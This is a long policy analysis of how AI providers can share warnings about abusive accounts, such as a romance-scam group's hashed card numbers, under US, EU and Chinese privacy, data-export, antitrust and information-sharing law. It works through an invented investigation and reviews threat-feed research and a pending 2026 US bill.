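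A provider that receives a warning about an account should permanently ban it only after finding evidence in its own records that the account broke the provider's rules. The main objection to waiting is that some attackers can steal a company's data in hours. In the meantime, the provider can take steps that are easy to undo, such as pausing an API key or asking for a new login while a reviewer looks at the account. If the key is stolen, pausing it also protects its owner.

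### How good shared indicators are in practice

Researchers have measured the quality of threat feeds, the lists of indicators that security companies and volunteers publish or sell. The feeds mostly cover malicious addresses, websites and files, so the results apply only loosely to customer accounts.

Feeds overlap little. Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of IP addresses between December 2017 and July 2018, including some from Facebook's ThreatExchange. Among addresses that scan the internet for weak points, 73% appeared in only one feed. For botnets, malware, remote exploits and spam, the figure was over 97%. *A different cup of TI?* compares two leading commercial vendors. Even for 22 groups both claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average, and one vendor listed the shared indicators about a month after the other.

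Low overlap between companies' indicators can mean that each company sees a different part of the threat, which would be a strong reason to share, or that many entries are wrong. Both are probably true. Whatever the cause, a recipient will rarely find one company's indicator confirmed by another's.

Some errors are obvious. Of the 47 feeds, 33 listed at least one address that was unreachable from the internet at the time, although a few feeds may include such addresses on purpose. Twelve feeds included addresses reserved for special uses such as private networks, and 21 included addresses of very popular websites. Buying more feeds does not solve the problem. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites research in which defenders used 7.7 intelligence providers on average, and warns that the volume of indicators produces an overwhelming number of false alarms.

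Many indicators also arrive late. Bouwman and colleagues compared indicators from two leading vendors with about a year of traffic records from government networks. About 248,000 indicators appeared in the traffic within 50 days before or after publication, and 81% of these were last seen before the vendor published them. One vendor's indicators were most active about 30 days before publication. The researchers could not check whether each sighting was a real attack, and government networks attract spies more than fraudsters. Still, the result suggests that recipients should search their old records as well as watch for new activity. An AI provider can easily search its payment and login records, and a card that a group stopped using last month may still lead to an account that is active today.

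*Helping hands* studies the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer network with more than 4,000 members. The coalition's strict automated checks kept false alarms low but also kept many members' own submissions off its shared list. The list mostly repeated what industry sources already had. In *The “Big Beast to Tackle”*, Geras and Schreck (2024) interviewed 25 experts and found that organisations want high-quality intelligence but may struggle to assess it systematically.

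### How sharing goes wrong

#### Copied bans

Suppose the American provider wrongly bans a customer and shares her card number. The French provider bans her because of the match and tells three other companies that two providers have confirmed the card, so they ban her too. She has lost five services, although only one company looked at any evidence. The American provider may then take the other bans as proof that it was right.

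Copying of this kind is common in computer security. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) covers 1,853 online collections of YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising malicious software. The collections contained more than 8.4 million rules, the vast majority of them duplicates, and rules were often old by the time other collections adopted them. Someone who found the same rule in 50 collections might mistake the copies for 50 independent checks.

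Each indicator should name the company that first saw it and the kind of evidence that company had. A recipient should report that it has confirmed an indicator only when it has found separate evidence.

#### Planted indicators

An abuser who knows that providers share phone numbers could type a journalist's number into dozens of fraudulent conversations, hoping that several companies would act against the journalist. A dishonest provider could put a competitor's best customers on its list. Private set intersection would make this harder to notice, because the recipient sees only the matches and cannot check the rest of the list for anything odd.

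Providers can reduce the risk by sharing identifiers they have verified, such as a card they have charged, and leaving out details that a user merely typed. This doesn't help when the card is stolen, which is another reason for the recipient to investigate.

#### Leaks that warn the abuser

Scammers can learn which cards to replace from a leaked message or a careless ban. If the French provider closes only the accounts that use one card, the group can work out what gave them away. Attackers can also subscribe to some feeds and watch for their own servers. In the study by Bouwman and colleagues, the chance of seeing an indicator on a given day fell by 3.2 percentage points after it was published. Some attackers may have reacted to being listed, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

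#### Errors that nobody can correct

A provider that keeps a list of recipients can tell them when a banned customer wins an appeal. Recipients can undo their own bans only if they know which bans relied on the indicator. Each indicator should therefore carry a reference number as well as an expiry date, and recipients need to record which accounts they reviewed because of it. Recipients that passed the indicator on with permission also have to pass on the correction.

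### The invented case: a draft message

The investigator writes two messages. One describes the group's method, from the affectionate letters to the parcel at the border, and includes the widowed-engineer instruction and the hours the group works. In it, she warns that a dating-advice business uses the same instruction, so the French team should not treat the instruction alone as proof. The other message contains keyed hashes of the group's payment cards.

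She labels both TLP:AMBER+STRICT and adds that the French provider may use them only to investigate this fraud. Each indicator has a reference number, the date she last saw it and an expiry date 60 days away. She rates the link between the cards and the fraud as nearly certain, but notes that some of the cards may be stolen.

She leaves out the names, the conversations and the victims' bank details. She also leaves out the appeal from the user who wrote that guards had told him what to type, because it would not help the French provider find any accounts and could put him in danger if it leaked. Then she sends both drafts to her company's lawyers, who have to decide whether the card hashes may go to France.

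## Checking privacy and data export law before sending

The lawyers start with the two drafts, the description of the scam group's method and the keyed card hashes. The card hashes are easier to send under American law because they contain nothing that a customer wrote. The description is easier to send under European law because it is hardly about any person, while a card number usually is. The lawyers therefore have to check each item under both the sender's and the recipient's law.

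### American law: contents and other records

The United States has no general privacy statute for businesses. The closest federal law is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and data kept on other people's computers. It covers services that let the public send and receive electronic messages, and services that store or process data for the public.

The Act protects the contents of a communication much more than other records about a customer. Contents are any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, and a covered provider may not knowingly disclose them to anyone unless an exception applies. The Act also restricts giving other records, such as names, login times, network addresses and card numbers, to American federal, state and local authorities, but it expressly lets a provider give them to anyone else. The American provider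 may therefore send the card hashes to France whether or not the Act covers chatbots. If a US agency ran the exchange, it could receive customer records only under an exception, such as the one for emergencies.

The widowed-engineer instruction in the other draft is a harder case. If the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, the instruction counts as contents, and a close summary of it may too.

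Whether the Act covers them is an open question. A provider that receives, processes and stores a customer's text looks much like the storage and processing services Congress had in mind. But someone who writes to a chatbot is arguably writing to the company rather than using it to reach somebody else. In 2005 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim against JetBlue over passenger records that had reached a contractor, because selling tickets on a website did not make the airline a communications service.

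The Act protects stored and processed data only if the provider has no authority to use the contents for other purposes, and many chatbot companies reserve the right to train models on conversations. A California appeals court relied on this condition in 2024, when it held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used customers' content for their own business. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a business customer whose contract forbids training could have more protection than a teenager whose free account allows it.

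If the Act does apply, the provider needs an exception to disclose the instruction. One exception is consent from the sender or the intended recipient. A provider that counts as the recipient of what people type could in theory consent to its own disclosure, but customers would then have almost no protection, and a court might well reject the argument. Getting users' consent through the terms of service is safer if the terms plainly mention sharing with other companies to stop fraud. In 2013 a federal judge let a lawsuit over Gmail proceed, partly because Google's general terms did not clearly tell users that it scanned their mail for advertising.

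The Act also allows disclosures necessary to protect the rights or property "of the provider of that service". This exception fits a warning about distillation much better than one about a romance scam. A separate 2015 law on sharing signs of hacking does not cover the romance scam either, because the scammers did not hack anything.

The financial risk is small in this case. A customer who wins can claim at least $1,000, so 50 accounts could cost $50,000, though some courts award the minimum only to people who prove actual harm. Scammers are unlikely to sue, but a wrongly banned customer might.

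### The French provider's reason for using the data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers what the French provider does with personal data, wherever the people concerned live. Personal data is any information about someone who can be identified, even indirectly, through a number or an online identifier. The regulation may not cover the American provider's own records of the scam group, whose members live outside the EU. It would cover them if the group had posed as German customers and signed up with the provider's Irish subsidiary.

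A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. The scammers will not consent, and no law clearly obliges the French provider to search for the cards, so it would rely on "legitimate interests". This ground requires that the provider or a third party has a legitimate interest, that the provider needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

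Two recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs in the regulation's preamble, describe legitimate interests that bear on abuse. Recital 47, in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, accepts data use that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest of the "data controller concerned", meaning the company that decides how to use the data. Recital 49, in VeraSafe's *Recital 49 Network and information security as overriding legitimate interest*, does the same for network security and mentions computer emergency response teams. Its examples, which DATUREX also reproduces, are unauthorised access, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. Recital 49 would therefore support a warning about the espionage group GTG-20006, but it would give little support to a warning about love letters.

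Recital 47 fits better, although the French provider is not the one losing money. It may still have a stake of its own, since stolen cards lead to refunds and the group forges documents on its service. Unlike the recitals, Article 6 of the regulation is binding, and it also covers the interests of third parties, so the French provider can rely on the interests of the German victims. European law is clearer on this point than the American exception.

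The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators to agree on guidance, says legitimate interests can justify a company's voluntary search for illegal content on its own service. Respondents to its consultation welcomed this, according to EDPB (2026). But telling a competitor what the search found goes further than searching one's own service. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* notes the board's warning that some security tools analyse the contents of communications on a large scale, which weighs against the company. In Britain, the regulator's guidance, the ICO's *What does Article 6(1)(f) say about legitimate interests?*, lists fraud prevention and network security among the purposes that count. A 2025 British law removed the balancing test for data use that is necessary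 to prevent crime.

#### Data about crimes

Article 10 of the GDPR is a bigger obstacle because a company needs more than a legitimate interest to process data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". The processing must be under the control of an official authority, or EU or national law must authorise it with safeguards.

Article 10 does not mention suspicion, which is all the French provider has. Britain's Data Protection Act expressly includes alleged offences, and a French regulator could read Article 10 the same way. France also has an unfavourable precedent. In 2004 its Constitutional Council struck down a clause that would have let companies keep files on offences to fight fraud. The clause did not settle how far companies could share the data, or whether the files could include people someone merely feared might commit an offence.

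The French provider can reduce the risk by recording what an account did and which of the provider's rules it broke, without calling the cardholder a fraudster. It should also keep the data only for this investigation. Some risk would remain, because a regulator could decide that a list of cards "linked to romance fraud" is about offences, whatever the list is called.

Sharing conversations raises a further problem, because Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. A romance scam victim's messages to the scammer may reveal all of these. Legitimate interests are not among the article's exceptions.

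#### Notice, objection and automatic bans

A company that receives someone's personal data from a third party must normally tell that person within a month. The French provider can withhold the notice if it would "seriously impair" the purpose of the processing, which it plainly would while the group is still active. The provider must then protect people in other ways, such as by stating in its public privacy notice that it receives fraud warnings from other companies.

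People can also object when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds. The EDPB considers this a harder test than the original balancing test and places the burden of proof on the company, but suggests that protecting the company's systems from serious immediate harm might qualify. It also notes that data from third parties is more likely to be inaccurate, which makes the right to correction especially important. Under Article 19, a company that corrects or erases data must tell each recipient unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Where the GDPR applies to the sender, the investigator's list of recipients therefore helps the company meet a legal duty.

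Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by software that significantly affect a person. Losing an account used for work may well count as a significant effect. The provider could argue that an automatic ban is necessary for its contract with the user, but it would then have to offer human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's automated score was itself such a decision when lenders relied heavily on it. By the same logic, a provider whose software labels cards as "nearly certain" fraud could be making the decision for every company that bans accounts based on that label.

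### Whether a hashed card number is still personal data

In September 2025, the Court of Justice changed how EU law determines whether coded data is personal. The case concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, which the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had sent to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) analyses the judgment, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. According to a summary on Mondaq, coded data may not be personal for a recipient when the risk of the recipient re-identifying people by reasonable means is insignificant. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, open for comment until 30 October 2026, follow the same approach, according to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou,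 2026).

This gives limited protection because the French provider holds the key and its own customers' card numbers, so any matching hash identifies a person. The provider has to treat the whole list as personal data from the start, since it cannot know which hashes will match until it has compared them all. It might argue that the unmatched hashes are not personal data, because a bare card number can be linked to a name only through the bank. Private set intersection would strengthen that argument by hiding the unmatched cards from the provider.

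The judgment also limits what a sender gains from hashing. The Court held that a sender who can identify people must tell them who may receive their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them. A French provider that hashes its customers' card numbers and sends them abroad must still name the categories of recipient in its privacy notice.

A proposed amendment could change the text of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a September compromise among the member states kept the general definition but added that coded data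 is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and the old text applies until the Parliament and the member states agree.

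### Sending an answer back to the United States

Unlike the American warning, the French provider's reply raises a data export question, because the GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU. Even a bare "yes, we found this one" is personal data, since the American provider knows which card the reference number stands for.

The simplest route is a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. For the United States, such a decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and made the privacy commitments it requires. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

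The framework's future is uncertain, since EU judges struck down both of its predecessors. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe, who has appealed (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The US Supreme Court then upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the companies' promises, and the European Commission's decision refers to the FTC's independence. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought down the two earlier agreements, says the ruling has "major implications". The EDPB asked the European Commission in July for a review.

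American and European officials told a conference in November that the trade commission could still enforce the promises. The European official, Louisa Klingvall, added that the ruling did not affect other ways of sending data. Both sides have an interest in defending their agreement, but they are right that it is still in force. The French provider can rely on the agreement if its American counterpart has joined.

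It would be prudent to sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses as well. These ready-made terms bind a foreign recipient to European standards and do not depend on the framework. But a company that uses them has to check whether the recipient's national law undermines them, so a judgment against American surveillance would weaken the clauses too.

Without either arrangement, the regulation allows transfers only in specific situations. One is when the transfer serves an important public interest that EU or national law recognises. Fighting fraud may well qualify, but regulators read this exception narrowly. As a last resort, a company may occasionally transfer data about a few people for its own compelling reasons. It must then tell the regulator and the people concerned, which in a fraud investigation would warn the scammers.

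### If the recipient were Chinese

If the group had its other 50 accounts at Alibaba instead of the French provider, the Stored Communications Act would apply in the same way, because a Chinese company is not an American authority either. Two other sets of rules would matter more.

#### The American rule on bulk data

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, which it calls "countries of concern". The rule also covers companies that are based in those countries or at least half owned by them. It applies to a message only if the data is sensitive, the volume is large, and the transfer is one of four kinds of deal.

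Card numbers probably count as personal financial data. Hashing does not exempt them, because the rule also covers coded and encrypted data. The volume threshold is more than 10,000 US persons within 12 months for financial data, and more than 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, such as names combined with phone numbers. The scam group's few cards are far below both thresholds, and only those stolen from Americans would count. But a standing exchange in which a provider sent a Chinese company 200 stolen American cards every week would pass the financial threshold in week 51.

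The four kinds of deal are data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements. Only data brokerage could cover a warning between providers. The rule defines it as selling data, licensing access to it, "or similar commercial transactions" in which the recipient did not collect the data from the people concerned. An unpaid warning about one group is hard to call commercial. An exchange in which members must contribute data to receive data looks more like a trade, and one that charges for access looks like a licence. Requiring members to contribute would discourage free riders, but it could also make the rule more likely to apply.

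The rule does not define when unpaid reciprocal sharing becomes a transaction, and it has no general exemption for threat intelligence, so the safest course is to stay well below the thresholds. An exchange that also has European members needs a contract clause, because an American company that brokers bulk data to any other foreign recipient must forbid that recipient to broker it onward to a country of concern.

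#### Chinese rules on the reply

Two Chinese laws that took effect in 2021 restrict what Alibaba could send back. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law does the same for personal information.

Neither article mentions foreign companies, so Alibaba could answer an American provider without breaking them, but answering the German police would break them. The American provider can promise not to volunteer the answer to the FBI, but it cannot promise to refuse a valid court order. Alibaba's lawyers might therefore see the reply as an indirect way of giving evidence to a foreign state, and advise against sending it.

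To send personal information abroad, the Chinese company must also pass a security assessment by the internet regulator, obtain a certification, or sign a standard contract. It normally has to tell the person and obtain separate consent, and Chinese law has no general ground like legitimate interests that it could rely on instead. Rules from March 2024 exempt many companies that send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year, but Chinese law treats financial accounts as sensitive, so sending data on even one card can fall outside that exemption. Two other exemptions might help. One covers emergencies that threaten people's lives, health or property, and the other covers data that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, which might include the accounts of a foreign scam group.

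A European provider would find it harder to send data in the other direction. The Commission has no adequacy decision for China, so the French provider would need standard clauses and evidence that Chinese law does not undermine them. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had not shown that European users' data was properly protected when staff in China had access to it, and TikTok appealed. Earlier that year noyb filed complaints about transfers to China by six companies, including TikTok, Temu and Xiaomi.

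The kind of abuse matters as much as the kind of data. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. If a provider sent a Chinese company details of the accounts behind a smear campaign by Chinese law enforcement, the information might reach the people who ran it. Sharing data about a romance scam carries less of this risk, since the Chinese authorities also pursue online fraud.

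### The objection to shared blacklists

Privacy groups have a historical example of what they fear. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept a secret file on more than 3,000 construction workers. More than 40 building firms used the file to screen applicants, and some workers were in it because they had complained about safety or belonged to a union. They lost jobs without knowing why and could not correct entries they didn't know existed.

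Human Rights Watch and other rights groups made a related complaint in 2020 about GIFCT's shared list of terrorist files. They objected that outsiders could not check its contents and that governments might influence it. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises another part of the proposed amendments. It fears that a special rule on legitimate interests for AI would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. A provider might well use that rule to justify a shared list, arguing that detecting abuse is part of operating an AI system.

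Industry replies that fraud changes quickly and that overly narrow rules help fraudsters. CIPL (2024), a think tank that companies support, argued that the EDPB's draft guidance read recitals 47 and 49 more restrictively than their text justifies, and asked for room to act early on new threats. Its members would benefit from that room, but its argument about the text has some merit. Recital 47 names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, although only for data use that is "strictly necessary".

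Dutch banks offer a more useful reply. They share a warning register under a protocol that the Dutch privacy regulator has approved. A bank that checks an applicant learns only that another institution has made an entry, and its fraud department then has to ask for the reason. Entries expire after eight years at most, and people can challenge them. The register does not remove the objection, because eight years is a long time to have trouble opening an account, but it shows that European law can allow a list of this kind if a regulator has examined it first.

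The privacy groups are right to object to a list that leads to automatic bans. If Anthropic had sent other providers every ban it made in the first half of 2026, the list would have included the 42,000 that it later reversed. Their objection is weaker against a warning to one company about one group, if the warning includes a reason and an expiry date and a person at the receiving company reviews it. The legal limits on automatic decisions and on data about crimes follow roughly the same pattern, since both restrict a large standing list most.

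### Which data can go

The table shows how these rules apply to the types of information a provider may hold, for a single investigation in which the recipient has agreed to limits on use.

| Data | US to France | France to US | Either to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Can go | Can go | Can go |
| Prompt patterns without names | Can go if users agreed to such sharing | Can go | Can go, but they reveal what the sender looks for |
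| Network addresses | Can go | Need the framework or standard clauses, unless they identify nobody | Only an attacker's own servers |
| Payment and phone identifiers | Can go hashed, under an agreement on use | Hashed, with the framework or standard clauses | Should usually stay |
| Names | Should usually stay | Should usually stay | Should stay |
| Conversations | Should stay | Should stay | Should stay |

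"Should stay" refers to sharing between companies. Different rules apply to police, and a provider may have good reason to send conversations to an investigator with a valid order. In some boxes, the law also allows more than the advice does. For example, American law lets a provider send a customer's name to almost any company in the world, even though names are poor indicators.

### The invented case: the lawyers' answer

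The American lawyers approve the card hashes first. The hashes are records, so the Stored Communications Act does not bar sharing them, and the French provider has a defensible legal ground for using them. The lawyers ask the investigator to replace "fraudsters' cards" with "cards used by accounts we closed for breaking our rules on deception". They also ask her to attach a short agreement that makes her limits on use binding and requires deletion once the hashes expire.

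The lawyers take longer over the widowed-engineer instruction. One wants to cut it in case a court decides that chatbot conversations are communications under the Act. Another points out that the company's terms tell users it may share information with other companies to prevent fraud, and that the instruction identifies nobody. They keep it but remove a sample letter that mentioned a victim's late husband.

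The French provider's lawyer agrees in advance what the reply may contain. Her company will report, for each reference number, whether it found an account breaking its rules, and may add hashes of other cards those accounts used. The American provider belongs to the Data Privacy Framework, and the two companies also sign the standard contractual clauses. The French lawyer delays notifying the individuals until the investigation ends and writes down her reasons so a regulator can check them. The companies have not sent anything yet, because they are competitors and their competition lawyers still have to read the drafts.

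## Checking competition law, sanctions and export controls

The American and French providers sell competing products, so their competition lawyers read the two drafts as messages between rivals. They check whether anything in the drafts could help the companies raise prices, divide customers or hold back products. Sanctions and export control lawyers check who will receive each message and whether its contents would help the recipient build or operate something. A French recipient raises few of these problems, but a Chinese or Russian one could raise several.

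### Why a warning between rivals carries legal risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat price fixing and market division as illegal "per se", without looking at the effects, and judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Executives who fix prices can go to prison, and businesses injured by an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses.

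Rivals can break competition law without agreeing on a price, because sharing detailed commercial information helps each of them predict what the other will do. Suppose the American provider warns the French one about a fraudulent reseller and adds that the reseller spent $400,000 a month at a 30% discount. The French provider now knows what its competitor charges a large customer, which it would not have learned from a hashed card number.

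The other danger is a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with somebody. If the two providers agreed to refuse a reseller that turned out to be honest, and the reseller lost $2 million in profits, it could claim $6 million, in full, from either company. The providers avoid most of this risk if each decides alone what to do about an account, as the investigator and the French team have already arranged.

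A US Supreme Court case from 1925 resembles the invented one. Cement makers had guaranteed builders a price on enough cement for a particular job, and some builders ordered the full amount from several makers and kept the surplus when prices rose. The makers began telling one another about these contracts. The Court held that companies may share information to protect themselves from fraud if each remains free to decide whether to act on it. The precedent fits stolen payment cards well, since the providers lose money on them, but it fits the fraud against the German victims less well because the providers lose nothing from it.

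The antitrust risk of a warning about a romance scam is therefore low. But somebody has to confirm this each time, and Just Security describes how much that discourages companies. In-house lawyers won't let researchers contact researchers at other companies directly, and busy researchers often don't think a long legal review is worthwhile. Small companies have even less time for it. Antitrust may also be a convenient excuse for companies that would rather not help a competitor. The large social media companies have shared hashes of terrorist material since 2017 without waiting for a special exemption.

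### American guidance and its withdrawal

Companies that defend computer networks had the same worry about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and differs from prices, output or business plans. Later that year the Justice Department told the operator of TruSTAR, a planned platform for companies to share reports of cyberattacks, that it did not intend to challenge the plan.

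For other kinds of cooperation, companies relied on general guidelines from 2000, which explained how the agencies analysed joint projects between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm, such as those whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who later became the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies did not replace the guidelines, so companies lost their main guide to how officials would judge a joint project.

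In 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market think tanks urged them to cover cooperation on AI security, according to Just Security. In April the Trump administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. By the summer the agencies had issued nothing on AI, and in November antitrust experts were still asking for guidance.

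A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but either often takes months. Providers could reasonably wait that long to set up a permanent exchange, but the scam group will have changed its cards by then. The guidance also reflects only how federal officials see the law, and does not bind a state attorney general or a customer who sues.

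### How the European Union differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, along with "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. It applies to an American company if the agreement or practice has effects in the EU. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to establish a concerted practice. The court presumes that a company that receives a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market will use it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

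European companies have more guidance than American ones. The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, include a chapter on exchanging information. They suggest passing sensitive data only to a "clean team" of people who make no commercial decisions, or to an independent trustee. A fraud team that never talks to the sales department would qualify as a clean team. Felstead notes that the EU considers research cooperation most valuable when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Two providers that each see half of a scam are in a similar position, though they are not doing research.

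The EU, however, has no general antitrust exemption for sharing threat intelligence. Its 2022 directive on network security encourages companies to exchange indicators and acknowledges that uncertainty about competition law discourages them from doing so, but it still requires them to comply with that law. A company can defend a restrictive agreement if the agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The French provider would have to make that argument itself.

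### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2015, lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. It also shields them from lawsuits over the sharing and overrides conflicting laws, presumably including the Stored Communications Act. To qualify, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of prices or customer lists.

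A foreign private company can be a partner, because the Act's definition of a private entity excludes only foreign powers. An American provider could therefore send the French provider the hotel Wi-Fi hackers' server addresses with the Act's full protection.

The Act probably does not cover the scam group's cards. It defines a threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it, but a scammer who asks a chatbot for a love letter is using the system as intended. The Act also excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", which is the basis for most account bans.

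Distillation and jailbreaks are harder to classify. Distillers open accounts under false names to extract what a company has kept secret, which looks like an attack on confidentiality, but they do it by asking ordinary questions. Business customers' contracts may not count as consumer terms, so the exclusion might not apply to them. A jailbreak could count as defeating a security control, which is one of the Act's examples of an indicator, but the control protects the public more than the computer. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the current AI risks. Felstead sees some merit in the view that research shared between AI developers could fall within it, but still thinks Congress should add an explicit exemption. A careful lawyer would follow Just Security, because a company that wrongly relied on the Act would learn of its mistake only in court.

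#### Lapses and short extensions

The Act originally ran until 30 September 2025 and lapsed when Congress did not renew it. A stopgap funding law revived it until 30 January 2026, and MeriTalk reported that Congress had left a longer renewal out of the annual defence bill. A further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

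As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not extended the Act past that date. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House leaders introduced a spending bill that day that would keep the Act in force until 19 March 2027. He also reports that the Act has lapsed a handful of times in two years.

The main obstacle to renewing the cyber information-sharing law is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, the outgoing Republican chairman of the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Trump administration wants a renewal of several years, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked for renewal until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The Democrats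 will control the Senate from January, and Maggie Hassan is expected to replace Paul as chair.

If the Act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force keeps its protection. But a sharing agreement that relies on the Act needs a clause covering lapses, and some lawyers will tell their clients to stop sharing during one.

### The 2026 bill

Just Security's article supports the U.S. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that would create a similar exemption for AI. Its writers work with the Law Reform Institute, which drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 July, and Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led it in the House. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*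 (2026), from Banks's office, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage.

The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about six risks:

- theft, distillation, weaponisation or covert development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by companies they control, where it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
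- disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, with a significant effect on security or public health
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- weak protection against unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

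Ordinary fraud is not on the list, so the bill would not protect the warning to the French provider even if Congress passed it. The table compares how the bill and the 2015 Act would apply to cases like those providers have reported.

| What two providers do | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share the server addresses of the hotel Wi-Fi hackers | Protected | Probably protected, as help against an offensive cyber weapon |
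| Share accounts that distil Claude for a Chinese company | Doubtful | Protected if the threat to national security is significant |
| Share a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons | Doubtful | Protected |
| Share the romance scammers' card hashes | Not protected | Not protected |
| Agree to delay a dangerous model | Not protected | Protected after notice to the Justice Department |

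#### The safeguards

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its action serving other purposes. This could be hard to prove for distillation, because stopping others from copying a model also protects the company's sales, and a plaintiff would surely argue that protecting sales was the purpose.

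A recipient would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. The sharing exemption would not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or the exchange of prices and costs. Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill does not name customer lists and future competitive plans among the forbidden exchanges, perhaps because companies fighting distillation need to discuss particular accounts. The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

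Companies that wanted to jointly delay or limit a model would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might never learn that competitors had agreed to hold a product back. A joint ban on one distiller might count as limiting the "use" of AI and so qualify, but the bill is unclear on this.

#### Status in Congress

PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* listed the Senate bill, S. 5105, as introduced in late August, which is the earliest stage. The sponsors had also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows that Latta offered a version in June. Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reports that senators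 had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that year's bill. The exemption was evidently not yet law on 17 November, when the US Chamber of Commerce published a debate among antitrust experts about whether Congress should create one.

### Sharing data is different from slowing down together

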